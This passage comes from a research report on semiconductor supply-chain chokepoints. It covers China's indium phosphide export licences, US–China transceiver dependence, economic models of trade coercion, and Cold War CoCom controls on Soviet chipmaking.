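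AXT and Sumitomo together make almost 80% of the substrates. At the other end of the supply chain, Cignal AI (2026) estimates that Innolight earned 34% of the world's revenue from data-centre optical components in the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research puts Innolight's share of data-centre transceivers at about 27%. The two research firms may be measuring different periods and products, but both rank Innolight first.

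American cloud companies buy over 60% of what the Chinese transceiver maker Innolight sells, by Cignal AI's estimate, and they have no other supplier of that size. Innolight relies on American and Japanese firms for its best lasers and signal processors. If the United States stopped Marvell from selling signal processors to Innolight, it would damage Innolight and leave American data centres short of transceivers.

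Lasers are already scarce. In July 2026 Lumentum's chief executive said the company was shipping over 30% less than its customers wanted. Tom's Hardware notes that his company's share price depends on the shortage, but NVIDIA acted on the same judgement in March, when it invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent and secured a claim on their future output.

Vallo, an analyst at Yole Group, argues that the shortage is of factory capacity for lasers reliable enough for large data centres, rather than of InP itself. These lasers must pass long tests before customers will accept them. Coherent is expanding this capacity by moving from 3-inch to 6-inch wafers, which have four times the area. It says it gets more than four times as many devices from each larger wafer, at less than half the cost. The market researcher LightCounting forecast in April 2026 that transceiver shortages would be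 over by the end of the year, but an analyst quoted by Reuters described Lumentum as sold out through 2028.

### China's licences for indium phosphide

In February 2025 China's commerce ministry began requiring licences to export indium phosphide (InP). According to *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026), the rule also covers trimethylindium and triethylindium, two indium compounds that laser makers use to grow layers on the wafer, and the technology for producing InP.

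AXT was badly placed. It makes most of its substrates in China, so it needs a Chinese permit to supply customers elsewhere, including those in its own country. It received its first permits in late June 2025. Its InP revenue shows how hard the wait hit, and how demand then returned. The figures come from Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*:

| Quarter | AXT's InP revenue |
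|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $3.6 million |
| January to March 2026 | $13.6 million |
| April to June 2026 | $30.7 million |

Part of this apparently full recovery came from sales inside China, where AXT needs no export permit. Sales to Chinese makers of InP lasers more than doubled in each of two successive quarters, and China now provides over half of AXT's revenue. One Chinese customer, Casela, has committed to buying $25.4 million of substrates during 2027, according to Semiconductor Today's *Nanjing-based Casela to buy $25.4m of InP wafers from AXT’s Tongmei*. The licences may therefore have shifted some of AXT's output towards Chinese laser makers, although some of that shift would probably have happened anyway because those firms were growing quickly.

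Reuters reports that a 6-inch InP wafer cost $5,000 by mid-2026, 250% more than before the controls, which implies an earlier price of about $1,400. Huxiu's Chinese business article *磷化铟衬底价格暴涨250% 国产6英寸技术突破改写供应链格局* (2026) also reports a 250% rise for high-end substrates in general, but the prices it gives rose from $800 to between $2,300 and $2,500, an increase of roughly 190 to 210%.

The licences alone cannot explain the laser shortage. Lumentum buys mainly from Sumitomo and JX, and Sumitomo told Reuters that China's controls had not affected its production, yet Lumentum was still unable to meet demand. The licences probably made the shortage worse for companies that depend on AXT, such as Coherent and two Taiwanese firms, LandMark and VPEC. They probably also raised prices for everyone by taking some substrates off the market.

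China's exports of unwrought indium fell by 72% between September 2024 and September 2025, according to US Geological Survey figures cited by Tom's Hardware, which attributes the fall to the controls. But Zhou's list of what the rule covers does not include plain indium. If that list is complete, exporters did not need a licence for the metal, and something else must explain at least part of the drop. The average American warehouse price rose only from about $340 to $390 a kilogram over the year, which does not suggest a severe shortage in 2025.

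A more doubtful estimate, from Huxiu, puts world demand for substrates in 2025 at about 2 million (counted as 2-inch wafers) and usable capacity at 600,000 to 700,000. Lumentum fell only about 30% short of meeting its orders, which would hardly have been possible if laser makers had received only a third of the substrates they needed. The demand figure may include hopeful or duplicated orders, which are common when customers fear a shortage.

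The licences did give China something to bargain with. Trade negotiators discussed InP before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, and Coherent's chief executive joined President Trump's delegation partly to raise the delays. Later that month China began approving a new batch of exports. Han (2026) reports in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* that people in the industry thought the relief was too small to end the shortage soon. Licensing suits this kind of bargaining because officials can speed up or slow down approvals without announcing a new policy.

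Buyers outside China responded partly by looking for other suppliers. LandMark signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo, and American laser makers are trying to make their own substrates. But a new plant usually takes two to three years, and customers must test its wafers at length before using them. Meanwhile, the same American companies have paid to secure more material from China. Wang (2026) reports in *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed* that Coherent agreed to prepay AXT $22.3 million for three years of 6-inch capacity. Lumentum reserved substrates until the end of 2031, with two deposits of $43.5 million each, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT announces long-term InP supply agreement with Lumentum*. These payments may help AXT expand, but it still needs permits to export the substrates.

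The controls also helped Chinese competitors, though perhaps less than one would expect. Yunnan Germanium plans to raise its capacity from 150,000 to 450,000 wafers a year, and Huxiu says its subsidiary and a Chinese laboratory have reached yields of 70 to 75% on 6-inch wafers. But these firms need export permits too, and a source at one large Chinese producer told Reuters he saw no sign of officials favouring domestic firms over AXT. He said his company would concentrate on customers at home. If that continues, China's laser makers will have plenty of substrates while their foreign rivals wait for supplies.

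### The American plan to keep out Chinese transceivers

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration wanted to ban imports of new models of Chinese transceivers. The ban would restrict imports rather than exports, but it would test the same dependence from the importing side. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, would carry it out through its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a security risk. Equipment on the list cannot get the authorisation it needs for sale in the United States.

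FCC documents do not show such a ban. A July draft order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (FCC, 2026), names drones, drone parts and routers as the recent additions to the list. On 28 July the FCC (2026) added foreign-made robots and power inverters. The final equipment rules left transceivers out, according to *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean report that cites the *South China Morning Post*. *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the FCC had still said nothing publicly about transceivers by 11 November. The ban was therefore a plan known from unnamed officials, and Cignal AI doubted from the start that it would go ahead.

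Its supporters worry that China could use transceivers to steal data, install malware or shut down a data centre. Cignal AI replies that a transceiver only converts signals, cannot store or analyse them, and is controlled by the equipment it plugs into. It adds that many cloud companies encrypt the traffic anyway. This is a good answer to the fear of spying but a weaker one to the fear of sabotage, because a module could stop working without reading any data.

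The cost would depend on what counts as "new" and what counts as "Chinese". Cignal AI thinks even a cheaper revision of an existing module might count as new. Officials are considering banning only modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second. Manufacturers do not expect to produce these in volume until 2028, which would give American suppliers time to expand. The definition of "Chinese" matters because Innolight has been adding factories in Thailand and Indonesia and sells abroad under the name TeraHop. A rule would miss those factories' modules if it were based on the country of manufacture rather than the company. The FCC's draft proposes to separate these two kinds of listing. In 2025 the agency tightened its definition of "produced by" to stop companies from avoiding the list by rebranding.

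An immediate ban on all Chinese optical modules would be very hard to absorb. The research firm TrendForce, cited by I-Connect007, estimates that Chinese companies have about 56% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for these modules. Cignal AI expects that Fabrinet, a large contract manufacturer, would need years to replace the main Chinese producers. Microsoft and other firms have lobbied against the plan, and the head of policy at one of their trade groups told Reuters that processors already bought could sit unused for lack of transceivers. He had a strong incentive to exaggerate, but the processors in a cluster do have to be connected before they can work together.

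China could also retaliate further up the supply chain. Transceivers contain isolators, which protect the laser from reflections by letting light through in only one direction. Isolators use crystals made with rare earths, and China could withhold those along with the InP.

### Photoresist and silicon wafers

Japan has the strongest position in materials for making the chips themselves. Japanese firms make around 90% of the photoresist for the most advanced chips. EUV machines deliver little light to the wafer, so most resists for them amplify its effect. The light releases a small amount of acid, and during baking each acid molecule sets off many reactions that make the resist soluble. The printed line becomes rough if the acid spreads too far, and may not clear if it spreads too little. The supplier and the chipmaker spend a year or more adjusting the recipe for a particular layer and machine.

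A photoresist's purity matters as much as its formula. In early 2019 one bad batch at a TSMC plant ruined so many wafers that the company reduced its quarterly revenue forecast by about $550 million. A chipmaker that has seen this happen will not change supplier just to save a little money. It also can't store enough resist to outlast a long embargo, since most resists keep for only months. Losing access to resist is therefore more dangerous than losing access to spare parts, which Chinese plants have been able to stockpile. The closest precedent is Japan's tightening of resist exports to South Korea in 2019, although both countries were US allies and other suppliers helped the Korean buyers.

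Silicon wafers give Japan less leverage. Shin-Etsu and Sumco make about half of the world's supply, but buyers can turn to GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea. Chinese firms make 300-millimetre wafers too, though chipmakers have been slower to trust them for the most advanced chips. Japan could raise costs by withholding wafers on its own, but it would need Taiwan, Germany and South Korea to join in to stop a determined buyer.

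### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China produces nearly all of the world's newly extracted gallium and more than half of its refined germanium. Gallium is used in radio and power chips and in the alloys in InP lasers, while germanium is used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China began requiring export licences for both in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. It suspended the ban in the truce of November 2025. The price of germanium outside China more than doubled.

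Refiners get gallium mainly as a by-product of aluminium, and germanium and indium mainly as by-products of zinc. A higher indium price does not lead companies to open zinc mines, because the indium is worth so little compared with the zinc. More smelters could install equipment to recover these metals, but that takes time and an owner who believes the price will stay high. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan produced gallium until they could not compete with Chinese prices. They could resume production much sooner than a Chinese company could learn to build an EUV machine. But China could end its restrictions and let the price collapse just as a new plant opened, so private investors may want a government guarantee first.

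Rare earths are 17 metals that go into strong magnets, lasers and polishing powders, some of which are used in chipmaking machines. China refines most of them. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven, and shortages of magnets soon stopped some car production lines abroad. In October it announced much broader rules, covering even some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of the value. This in effect copied the American foreign direct product rule. Officials were to review exports for use in advanced chips case by case. China then suspended the October rules for a year under the truce.

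The United States loosened technology controls twice in 2025 after China had restricted minerals. It lifted restrictions on chip design software for China in July, and it agreed to allow some exports of the H200 after China's October rules. The link to minerals is clearer for the software, because American officials had described that restriction as a response to China withholding rare earths. It is less certain for the H200. The Institute of Geoeconomics suggests that the United States may also have been willing to sell it because NVIDIA's newer processors were so far ahead. NVIDIA had also pressed for the sales.

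Timing gives China an advantage in such disputes. A car plant without magnets can stop within weeks, and AXT's customers felt the lack of permits within months, while a Chinese chip designer without new software might not fall visibly behind for a year or two. But other countries know how to produce most of what China withholds, and each restriction gives them a reason to pay for doing so. In a long contest, the restrictions are therefore worthwhile for China only until replacement capacity is built.

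## Economic models of supplier power

China gets leverage from its minerals because foreign buyers need them far more than China needs the revenue. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a book about how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbours. He argued that trade benefits both sides, but not necessarily equally. If a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up only 2% of the neighbour's imports, ending the trade would cause a crisis in the small country while barely affecting the large one.

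Hirschman also devised an index of how heavily a country's trade depends on a few partners. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) notes that economists now use it mostly to measure competition between firms. He described a defence, the "supply effect", in which a country stockpiles goods and buys from reliable partners. A column on interest.co.nz compares this with today's efforts to become self-sufficient in semiconductors.

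In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman studied whole networks rather than pairs of countries. Firms seeking efficiency tend to create hubs that handle much of the world's business. Hubs grow because users join the system that others already use, and because the busiest supplier learns the fastest. ASML and TSMC owe much of their position to this faster learning. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

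A government can use a hub on its territory to put pressure on other countries only if domestic laws and agencies let it give the orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its European allies could monitor banks and cut them off through SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments. On the internet, the United States could collect information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries out. In lithography, the hub is in the Netherlands, so the United States needs either Dutch cooperation or a legal claim over American parts in the machines.

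Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their theory. They also expect hubs to resist change only in the short to medium term, which could easily mean a decade when change requires developing a new lithography machine.

### Three conditions for a chokepoint

In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) sets three conditions for a true chokepoint: a country or coalition is dominant, there are no short-term substitutes, and cutting buyers off hurts them much more than it hurts the supplier.

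Medical masks were not a chokepoint, because substitutes soon appeared. In early 2020 the United States imported about three quarters of its masks from China, and shelves emptied when China restricted exports. But masks are simple to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Rare earths are harder to replace quickly, because a new mine typically takes nine years to start producing.

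Rare earths also show that a supply cutoff can cost the buyer far more than the supplier. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30% of the American supply of neodymium, a single rare earth, would cost the American economy over $600 billion. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the damage would far exceed China's lost sales.

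Fishman also counts NVIDIA's AI processors as a chokepoint, since the company has more than 85% of the market. They are a weaker example than EUV machines because Chinese firms already sell AI processors, though worse ones, while none sells an EUV machine.

### Why the last few per cent matter most

Suppliers with 65% and 95% of a market both have a dominant share, but the difference in their power is much larger than the difference in share suggests. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, measure a supplier's power by how much worse off the buyer would be without that supplier. This loss is the most the supplier can extract by threatening to stop sales, because the buyer would be better off refusing any larger demand.

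Part of their calculation gives the effect on the cost of an imported input:

price multiplier = (1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

Here s is the coalition's share of what the target country spends on importing the input, and e is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If e is 3 and one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, purchases from the first fall by about 3% relative to purchases from the second. The multiplier applies to the input's price index, which is the cost of getting the same usefulness from the whole mix of suppliers. A multiplier of 2 means that this cost doubles when the coalition stops supplying the country.

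The formula follows from a standard assumption in trade economics that e stays the same however much buyers switch. If P is the price index, then P^(1 − e) is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each supplier's fraction of the sum equals its share of spending. Removing the coalition leaves a fraction 1 − s of the sum. Solving for the new P gives the multiplier.

These results use invented shares and elasticities:

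| Coalition's share (s) | e = 2 | e = 3 | e = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 65% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Suppose three countries supply 95% of an input and e is 3. If all three stop selling to the target, the input costs it 4.5 times as much. If one of them, with 30% of the market, keeps selling, the input costs only 1.7 times as much, which removes about four fifths of the price increase. A defector with just 10% of the market would remove more than half of it. This is the best theoretical reason for the United States to spend years persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to join its controls, even where American firms lead the market.

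The same arithmetic can also help the target. Clayton and colleagues argue that a small or medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure if it has an alternative supplier with a tenth of the market. Domestic producers also reduce the pressure. If a fifth of the target's spending already goes to its own firms, the multiplier falls from 4.5 to about 3, assuming, as Clayton and colleagues do, that the elasticity between home and foreign goods is half that between foreign suppliers.

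The results in the table also depend heavily on e. To estimate American and Chinese power, Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods in general and 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace. As e approaches 1, even a supplier with a tiny share can stop production, because no other input can replace what it supplies. Chipmaking has many inputs that are this hard to replace. For example, a plant without photoresist cannot compensate by buying more etching machines, even if resist was a tiny part of its spending.

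In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a government gains power by threatening to withdraw several inputs at once. The threat works best with inputs that are widely used, add a lot of value and have poor substitutes. Design software, chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory all fit that description to some degree, and the United States has restricted all three.

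The formula understates the harm to the target because it assumes the remaining suppliers can serve every new customer at the old price. A second supplier with 10% of the market weakens a chokepoint only if it can expand. Constant prices are a reasonable assumption when a small country switches banks, but China buys a large part of the world's chipmaking equipment, and Nikon could not quickly build enough immersion machines to replace ASML's.

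### How a control creates its own competitors

Buyers usually find it easier to switch over time as they test new suppliers, redesign products and retrain engineers, which raises e in the formula. At a share of 95%, a rise in e from 2 to 6 cuts the multiplier from 20 to 1.8, even if the coalition keeps every member. Clayton and colleagues calculate power over the medium run, after buyers have rearranged their purchases. They leave the time needed to build new capacity for later research, although for chips it may matter more than anything in the calculation.

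A control also gives firms a stronger reason to develop substitutes. In a hypothetical example, a Chinese toolmaker would have to spend $1 billion to develop an etching machine. While its customers can buy American machines, it expects a profit of $20 million a year, or $200 million over ten years, so it does not invest. After a ban on the American machines, it expects $200 million a year, or $2 billion over ten years, which makes the project worthwhile. More sales also bring more experience and lower unit costs, which can make the machine competitive even after the ban ends.

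The firm's decision depends on how long it expects the ban to last. If it thinks the ban will end after three years and its customers will switch back to American machines, it expects only $600 million and may not invest. A control that officials keep tightening and relaxing could therefore discourage private investment. But it could also persuade customers to keep a domestic supplier in reserve, and the Chinese government can pay for projects that no private investor would fund.

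The prospect of a control can have the same effect as the control itself. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) shows that a supplier loses power both when buyers prepare for a threat and when they find alternatives after the supplier carries it out. This makes it hard to say when a control on China began to encourage substitutes, since Chinese firms could see what was happening to Huawei years before the broader rules of 2022.

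A larger reward does not guarantee that a toolmaker can build a working machine, though. The same export control that raises the reward can also deprive the toolmaker of foreign parts and its customers of the engineers who used to teach them. Theory alone cannot show whether the extra incentive outweighs these losses, and the answer probably differs between a cleaning machine and an EUV mirror. Studies of Chinese firms' research spending and patents can measure the response, but an increase in research does not mean that firms have produced a substitute.

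### Acting early or holding back

Fishman thinks governments should rarely tighten restrictions step by step, because the target starts adapting as soon as they impose the first measure and is better prepared for each later one. Chinese chipmakers' stockpiling of machines before expected controls fits his argument well, since a sudden and complete ban would have left them with fewer machines.

It would also have needed allies who were ready to act on the same day. Governments benefit from acting early and from acting together, but they can seldom do both. Under the invented market shares used earlier, a government that acts alone with 65% of the market multiplies the target's cost by 1.7, while one that waits for a partner with another 30% multiplies it by 4.5. But if negotiations take two years and the target stockpiles in the meantime, much of the advantage of waiting disappears.

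The right timing also depends on the purpose. If the United States wants to weaken China's military before a possible war over Taiwan, Fishman's logic favours cutting off technology now. If it wants to deter an attack, it should let China become more dependent and hold back the cutoff as a threat. It can't do both with the same product. The United States has already blocked EUV machines, so it can no longer threaten to block them, although it could offer to lift the ban.

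The case for restraint is that countries may reduce their dependence on a supplier if they expect it to coerce them. In the simplest version of the model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, every foreign government expects the dominant power to exploit its position, so each country cuts itself off completely and relies on an inferior domestic alternative. All of those countries end up worse off than they would be without coercion. If the dominant power can commit to demanding less, other countries stay in its network, and it gains more than it would if they had all left.

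This is a strong argument against using chip controls for every trade dispute, but a weaker one for selling China the most advanced chips. China announced in 2014 that it aimed to lead the whole supply chain, so American restraint would have had to overcome an existing policy. A promise of restraint made now would also be hard to believe. Fishman thinks only legal limits on the president's powers would reassure other governments. He also recommends acting with allies, so that buyers worried about American sanctions cannot switch to an equally good European or Japanese supplier.

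### Two rival great powers

Most of these models have one dominant power, but the United States and China can each threaten the other. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two great powers that trade with each other while competing for influence over the rest of the world. Its leading example is the sale of American chips to China.

In this model, each power first decides how far to restrict the inputs it sells to its rival. Then both make demands on other countries and threaten to withdraw their technology from any that refuse. Finally, all the countries produce and trade. The important players are the countries that buy from both powers. Selling chips to China earns the United States a profit, but Chinese firms use the chips to build AI products. A country that can buy good Chinese AI has less to fear from losing American AI.

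Whether the United States should sell depends largely on how similar the two countries' AI products are:

- If they do the same job, Chinese AI is a ready replacement for American AI. Restricting chips makes the replacement worse or more expensive, which strengthens American threats. Clayton and colleagues call this policy containment.
- If they do different jobs, Chinese AI does little to weaken American threats. The United States gains more by selling chips at a good profit, a policy they call accommodation.

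Containment also becomes more attractive when the countries in the middle benefit more from American products. Those countries may do better under containment than under accommodation, because the two powers' opposing demands partly cancel out.

In a possible extension, the two powers threaten each other, then strike a bargain and withdraw their threats. The threats still affect how they divide the gains. The exchange of chip design software for rare earths in 2025 looked much like this. Clayton and colleagues also suggest, without proving it, that a leading power has less reason for restraint when a rival is rising, because it may lose its position even if it holds back.

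In the model, the United States has a reason to restrict chips even though military power is left out. That omission makes the model a poor guide to controls whose declared purpose is military. A government might reasonably refuse a profitable sale because the chips could improve a rival's weapons, even if the sale made no difference to the government's own influence in third countries.

### Where the models fit chips poorly

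EUV machines show the limits of treating a control as a price increase. ASML is the only seller, so s is 100% and the multiplier is infinite. Clayton and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the share is always below 100%. One could instead count EUV as part of the whole lithography market, where ASML's share is about 83%. With e at 3, the multiplier would be only 2.4.

Neither result describes a Chinese chip plant. The plant can use multi-patterning instead of EUV at a higher cost, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it lacks the machine it needs, and more money helps only if it pays for inventing one. Progress towards that machine may not affect chip production for years and then increase it sharply within a short time, whereas in the formula every small gain in an alternative's market share reduces the coalition's power.

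The models also omit machines already delivered. A bank cut off from SWIFT can no longer send messages through it, but a chip plant that can't buy another immersion machine keeps the ones it has. A ban on sales therefore at first only limits how fast the plant can expand.

Finally, most of these models describe coercion, in which the target can regain access by giving in. The controls on advanced chipmaking mainly aim to deny China a technology, and the United States has not named a concession that would end them. A country that cannot regain access by making concessions has a strong reason to keep funding a substitute, even if it will be worse and more expensive for many years.

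## CoCom, Wassenaar and the Soviet chip industry

From 1949 until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on what they sold it. The Soviet government responded by copying, spying and building its own chip industry. No other coalition has withheld advanced technology from a large rival for so long.

### How CoCom worked

The allies coordinated through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), by the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, explains that they never signed a treaty because some governments wanted to play down the trade discrimination. The members met weekly, according to Mastanduno in Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (2025). The meetings were secret,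 and the trade economist Bown (2023) notes that decisions had to be unanimous.

CoCom's members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and "dual-use" goods, which had both civilian and military uses, such as computers and machine tools. If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to Moscow, it applied to the French government, which could ask CoCom for an exception by arguing that the computer no longer mattered militarily or would probably stay in civilian hands. Any other member could block the request. If none did, the French government issued the licence, and French customs officers and courts dealt with any violations. CoCom had 14 staff in the 1980s and could not punish anyone.

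As tensions eased in the 1970s, CoCom members asked for thousands of exceptions to the export controls each year. The United States increased its requests, and the other members followed. In one case, the Nixon administration let the American firm Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped improve the guidance of Soviet missiles.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American officials also pressed the allies to add personal computers, including models anyone could buy in a shop, to the control lists. Such a rule is nearly impossible to enforce, and it frustrates allies whose help is needed for more important controls.

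### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. The Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg supplied the computers that guided them. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so the companies told their own governments that the equipment was simpler than it was. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. NATO tracked Soviet submarines by their noise, and more precisely cut propellers are quieter.

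American intelligence analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987, several years after the delivery. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba Machine had at first refused to sell, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were already selling similar machines. The French government later defended those sales partly by arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits.

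The Japanese government stopped Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and raised its penalties for illegal exports. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. These measures may have deterred other firms, but the Soviet Union already had the machines. The damage from the sale is also hard to estimate, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1970s.

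### How far behind Soviet chips were

Estimates of the Soviet lag in chips vary widely. The main American ones come from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) and from Defense Department figures that Lind and Mastanduno collected. Asia Times (2022) gives a figure for the end of the Cold War but doesn't explain how it was derived.

| Source of estimate | Technology | Period | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
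| Defense Department | Microelectronics | mid-1970s | 10–12 years |
| Maurice Mountain, Defense Department | Electronics | 1978 | 2–5 years |
| CIA | Microprocessors | 1985 | 4–6 years |
| CIA | Memory chips | 1985 | 3–5 years |
| Defense Department | Microelectronics | mid-1980s | 4–6 years |
| Asia Times | Electronics | late 1980s | 7–10 years |

The Defense Department argued that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the American lead from 10–12 years to 4–6 in a decade. The 4–6 year figure agrees with the CIA's, but the 10–12 year figure is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate. The department was also campaigning for tighter controls, and a rapid Soviet advance supported its case.

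The CIA measured the lag by comparing the dates on which each country first delivered an equivalent product, so a small batch of poor Soviet chips counted as much as mass production of good ones. It thought the American lead would have been at least several years longer if it could have accounted for volume and quality. Firms outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. On fragmentary evidence, the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a thousandth and a hundredth of that, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. Low output also slowed improvement, because manufacturers learn what causes defects by making chips in large numbers.

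### Copying, spying and smuggling

Soviet designers mostly copied American chips. Their version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor even kept part of Intel's product number. The CIA estimated that the copies it could identify came out four to seven years after the originals. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a copy that arrives four years late has a quarter as many as the newest chips.

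Soviet plants could not manufacture a chip well just by copying its design. Many Soviet processors used bit-slice designs, in which several simple chips share the work of one complex chip. Western firms used them too, but the CIA found them in Soviet products where they made no commercial sense, and concluded that the plants could not reliably make the complex chip.

The Soviet government ran two large programmes to get originals to copy and machines to make the copies. Gates (1985), then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, described them in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a paper he circulated that September. In the first programme, weapons designers requested particular documents and devices from a military commission, which passed the requests to the intelligence services and other collectors. The second used private traders and front companies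 to buy factory equipment in bulk. By the early 1980s, the second programme had obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some of them legally.

One of these traders, the West German Richard Mueller, had more than 75 firms at one time. In 1983 he tried to send seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips, to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

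Collectors filled about a third of the commission's requests each year, and the paper that Gates circulated treats this as a strong sign that Western controls and counter-espionage had some effect. That is plausible, but some requests may have failed for lack of money or time. The count also gives a minor manual the same weight as a machine that a whole plant needed.

### East Germany's megabit chip

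East Germany tried harder than any other Soviet ally to keep up. In 1977 its ruling party learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics, according to Marotz's *On the way to world class* (2014), an article for Berlin's DDR Museum. The government turned to industrial espionage and spent billions on research because the economy relied partly on machine tool exports, and customers now expected these tools to contain modern electronics.

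In 1986 East Germany's Politburo decided to develop a memory chip that could hold one megabit, or about 35 typed pages. It would be the first in the Eastern bloc, according to the German weekly Jungle World. A research centre in Dresden developed it with Carl Zeiss Jena, the eastern half of the optics company whose western half now supplies ASML's mirrors. On 12 September 1988 the engineers presented the chip to Erich Honecker, the country's leader, but some of them had secretly swapped it for a similar part, according to Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*.

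Toshiba had been mass-producing one-megabit chips for two years by then. By the CIA's measure, which compared first samples, East Germany had therefore closed most of the nine-year gap. But it made the chip only in small numbers, each would have cost about 100 times as much as its Western equivalent, and Toshiba was already developing a four-megabit chip. A government that spends enough can therefore produce a sample of an advanced chip under an embargo without being able to make chips its factories can afford to use.

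### Did the embargo cause the lag?

Some writers think the controls were effective. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", despite constant complaints at the time that it didn't. Philip Hanson, whose research on Soviet imports of Western technology Lind and Mastanduno treat as authoritative, was more cautious. He thought the embargo "probably" delayed Soviet military development.

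The other explanation is that central planning would have kept the Soviet Union behind anyway. Factory managers who stopped a production line to install something new risked missing their quotas. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about one another's work, and design institutes sometimes produced chips that the factories then had to redesign. In 1985 the CIA listed about ten reasons of this sort for the Soviet lag in computers and did not include Western export controls.

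The record of a factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, supports this view. The Soviet Union bought the factory complete from a Japanese firm, with full documentation, to make plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory. The plant could in principle produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million, under 5% of its capacity for that period. According to the CIA's report, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Soviet Union had the technology but could not use it properly. The technology was also out of date when it arrived, since the Japanese firm stopped making plated-wire memory in the year it handed over the plant.

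Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) reviewed earlier research in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution. They report that even studies designed to detect an effect of the controls on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of one. They also point out that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, but the Soviet Union did not catch up during that time. This suggests that the controls were not the main obstacle.

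This is a good argument that the controls were not the main cause of the lag, but not that they had no effect. The most sensitive goods stayed under control throughout the 1970s, and if the Defense Department's figures are even roughly right, the gap narrowed in those years. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) describes hard evidence on the Cold War controls as scarce, and cites a former CIA economist, James Noren, who recalled that the agency was "consistently bearish" about them. Noren's reasons were that the United States often failed to get its allies to cooperate and that the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

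The two explanations are also compatible. The CIA thought that complete factories or detailed know-how from the West or Japan would let the Soviet Union narrow a particular gap, "at least temporarily". If so, withholding them kept some gaps wider. Most likely, planning caused most of the lag and the embargo added to it, but nobody has managed to measure how much.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994, when its members no longer had a common enemy. In 1996 a larger group of governments replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after a Dutch town. They were more worried about countries such as Iran and North Korea than about any great power, and they gave themselves much less authority over one another:

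| | CoCom | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Soviet bloc and China | None named |
| Members | United States, most NATO allies, Japan | 42 states by 2017, including Russia |
| Adding an item to the list | All members must agree | All members must agree |
| Selling a listed item | Any member could block an exception | Each government decides for itself |

CoCom needed unanimity to change its control lists, and Wassenaar still does, but Russia is a member of Wassenaar and can block a new control aimed at itself or at a friendly country. Since 2018 this has been one reason for governments to coordinate their chip controls outside Wassenaar.

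Wassenaar members tell one another about some of their sales and refusals, but a refusal by one does not bind the rest, so a buyer who cannot get an American machine can still try a Japanese supplier. China is not a member, and the members never agreed to target it.

### Chip equipment for China before 2018

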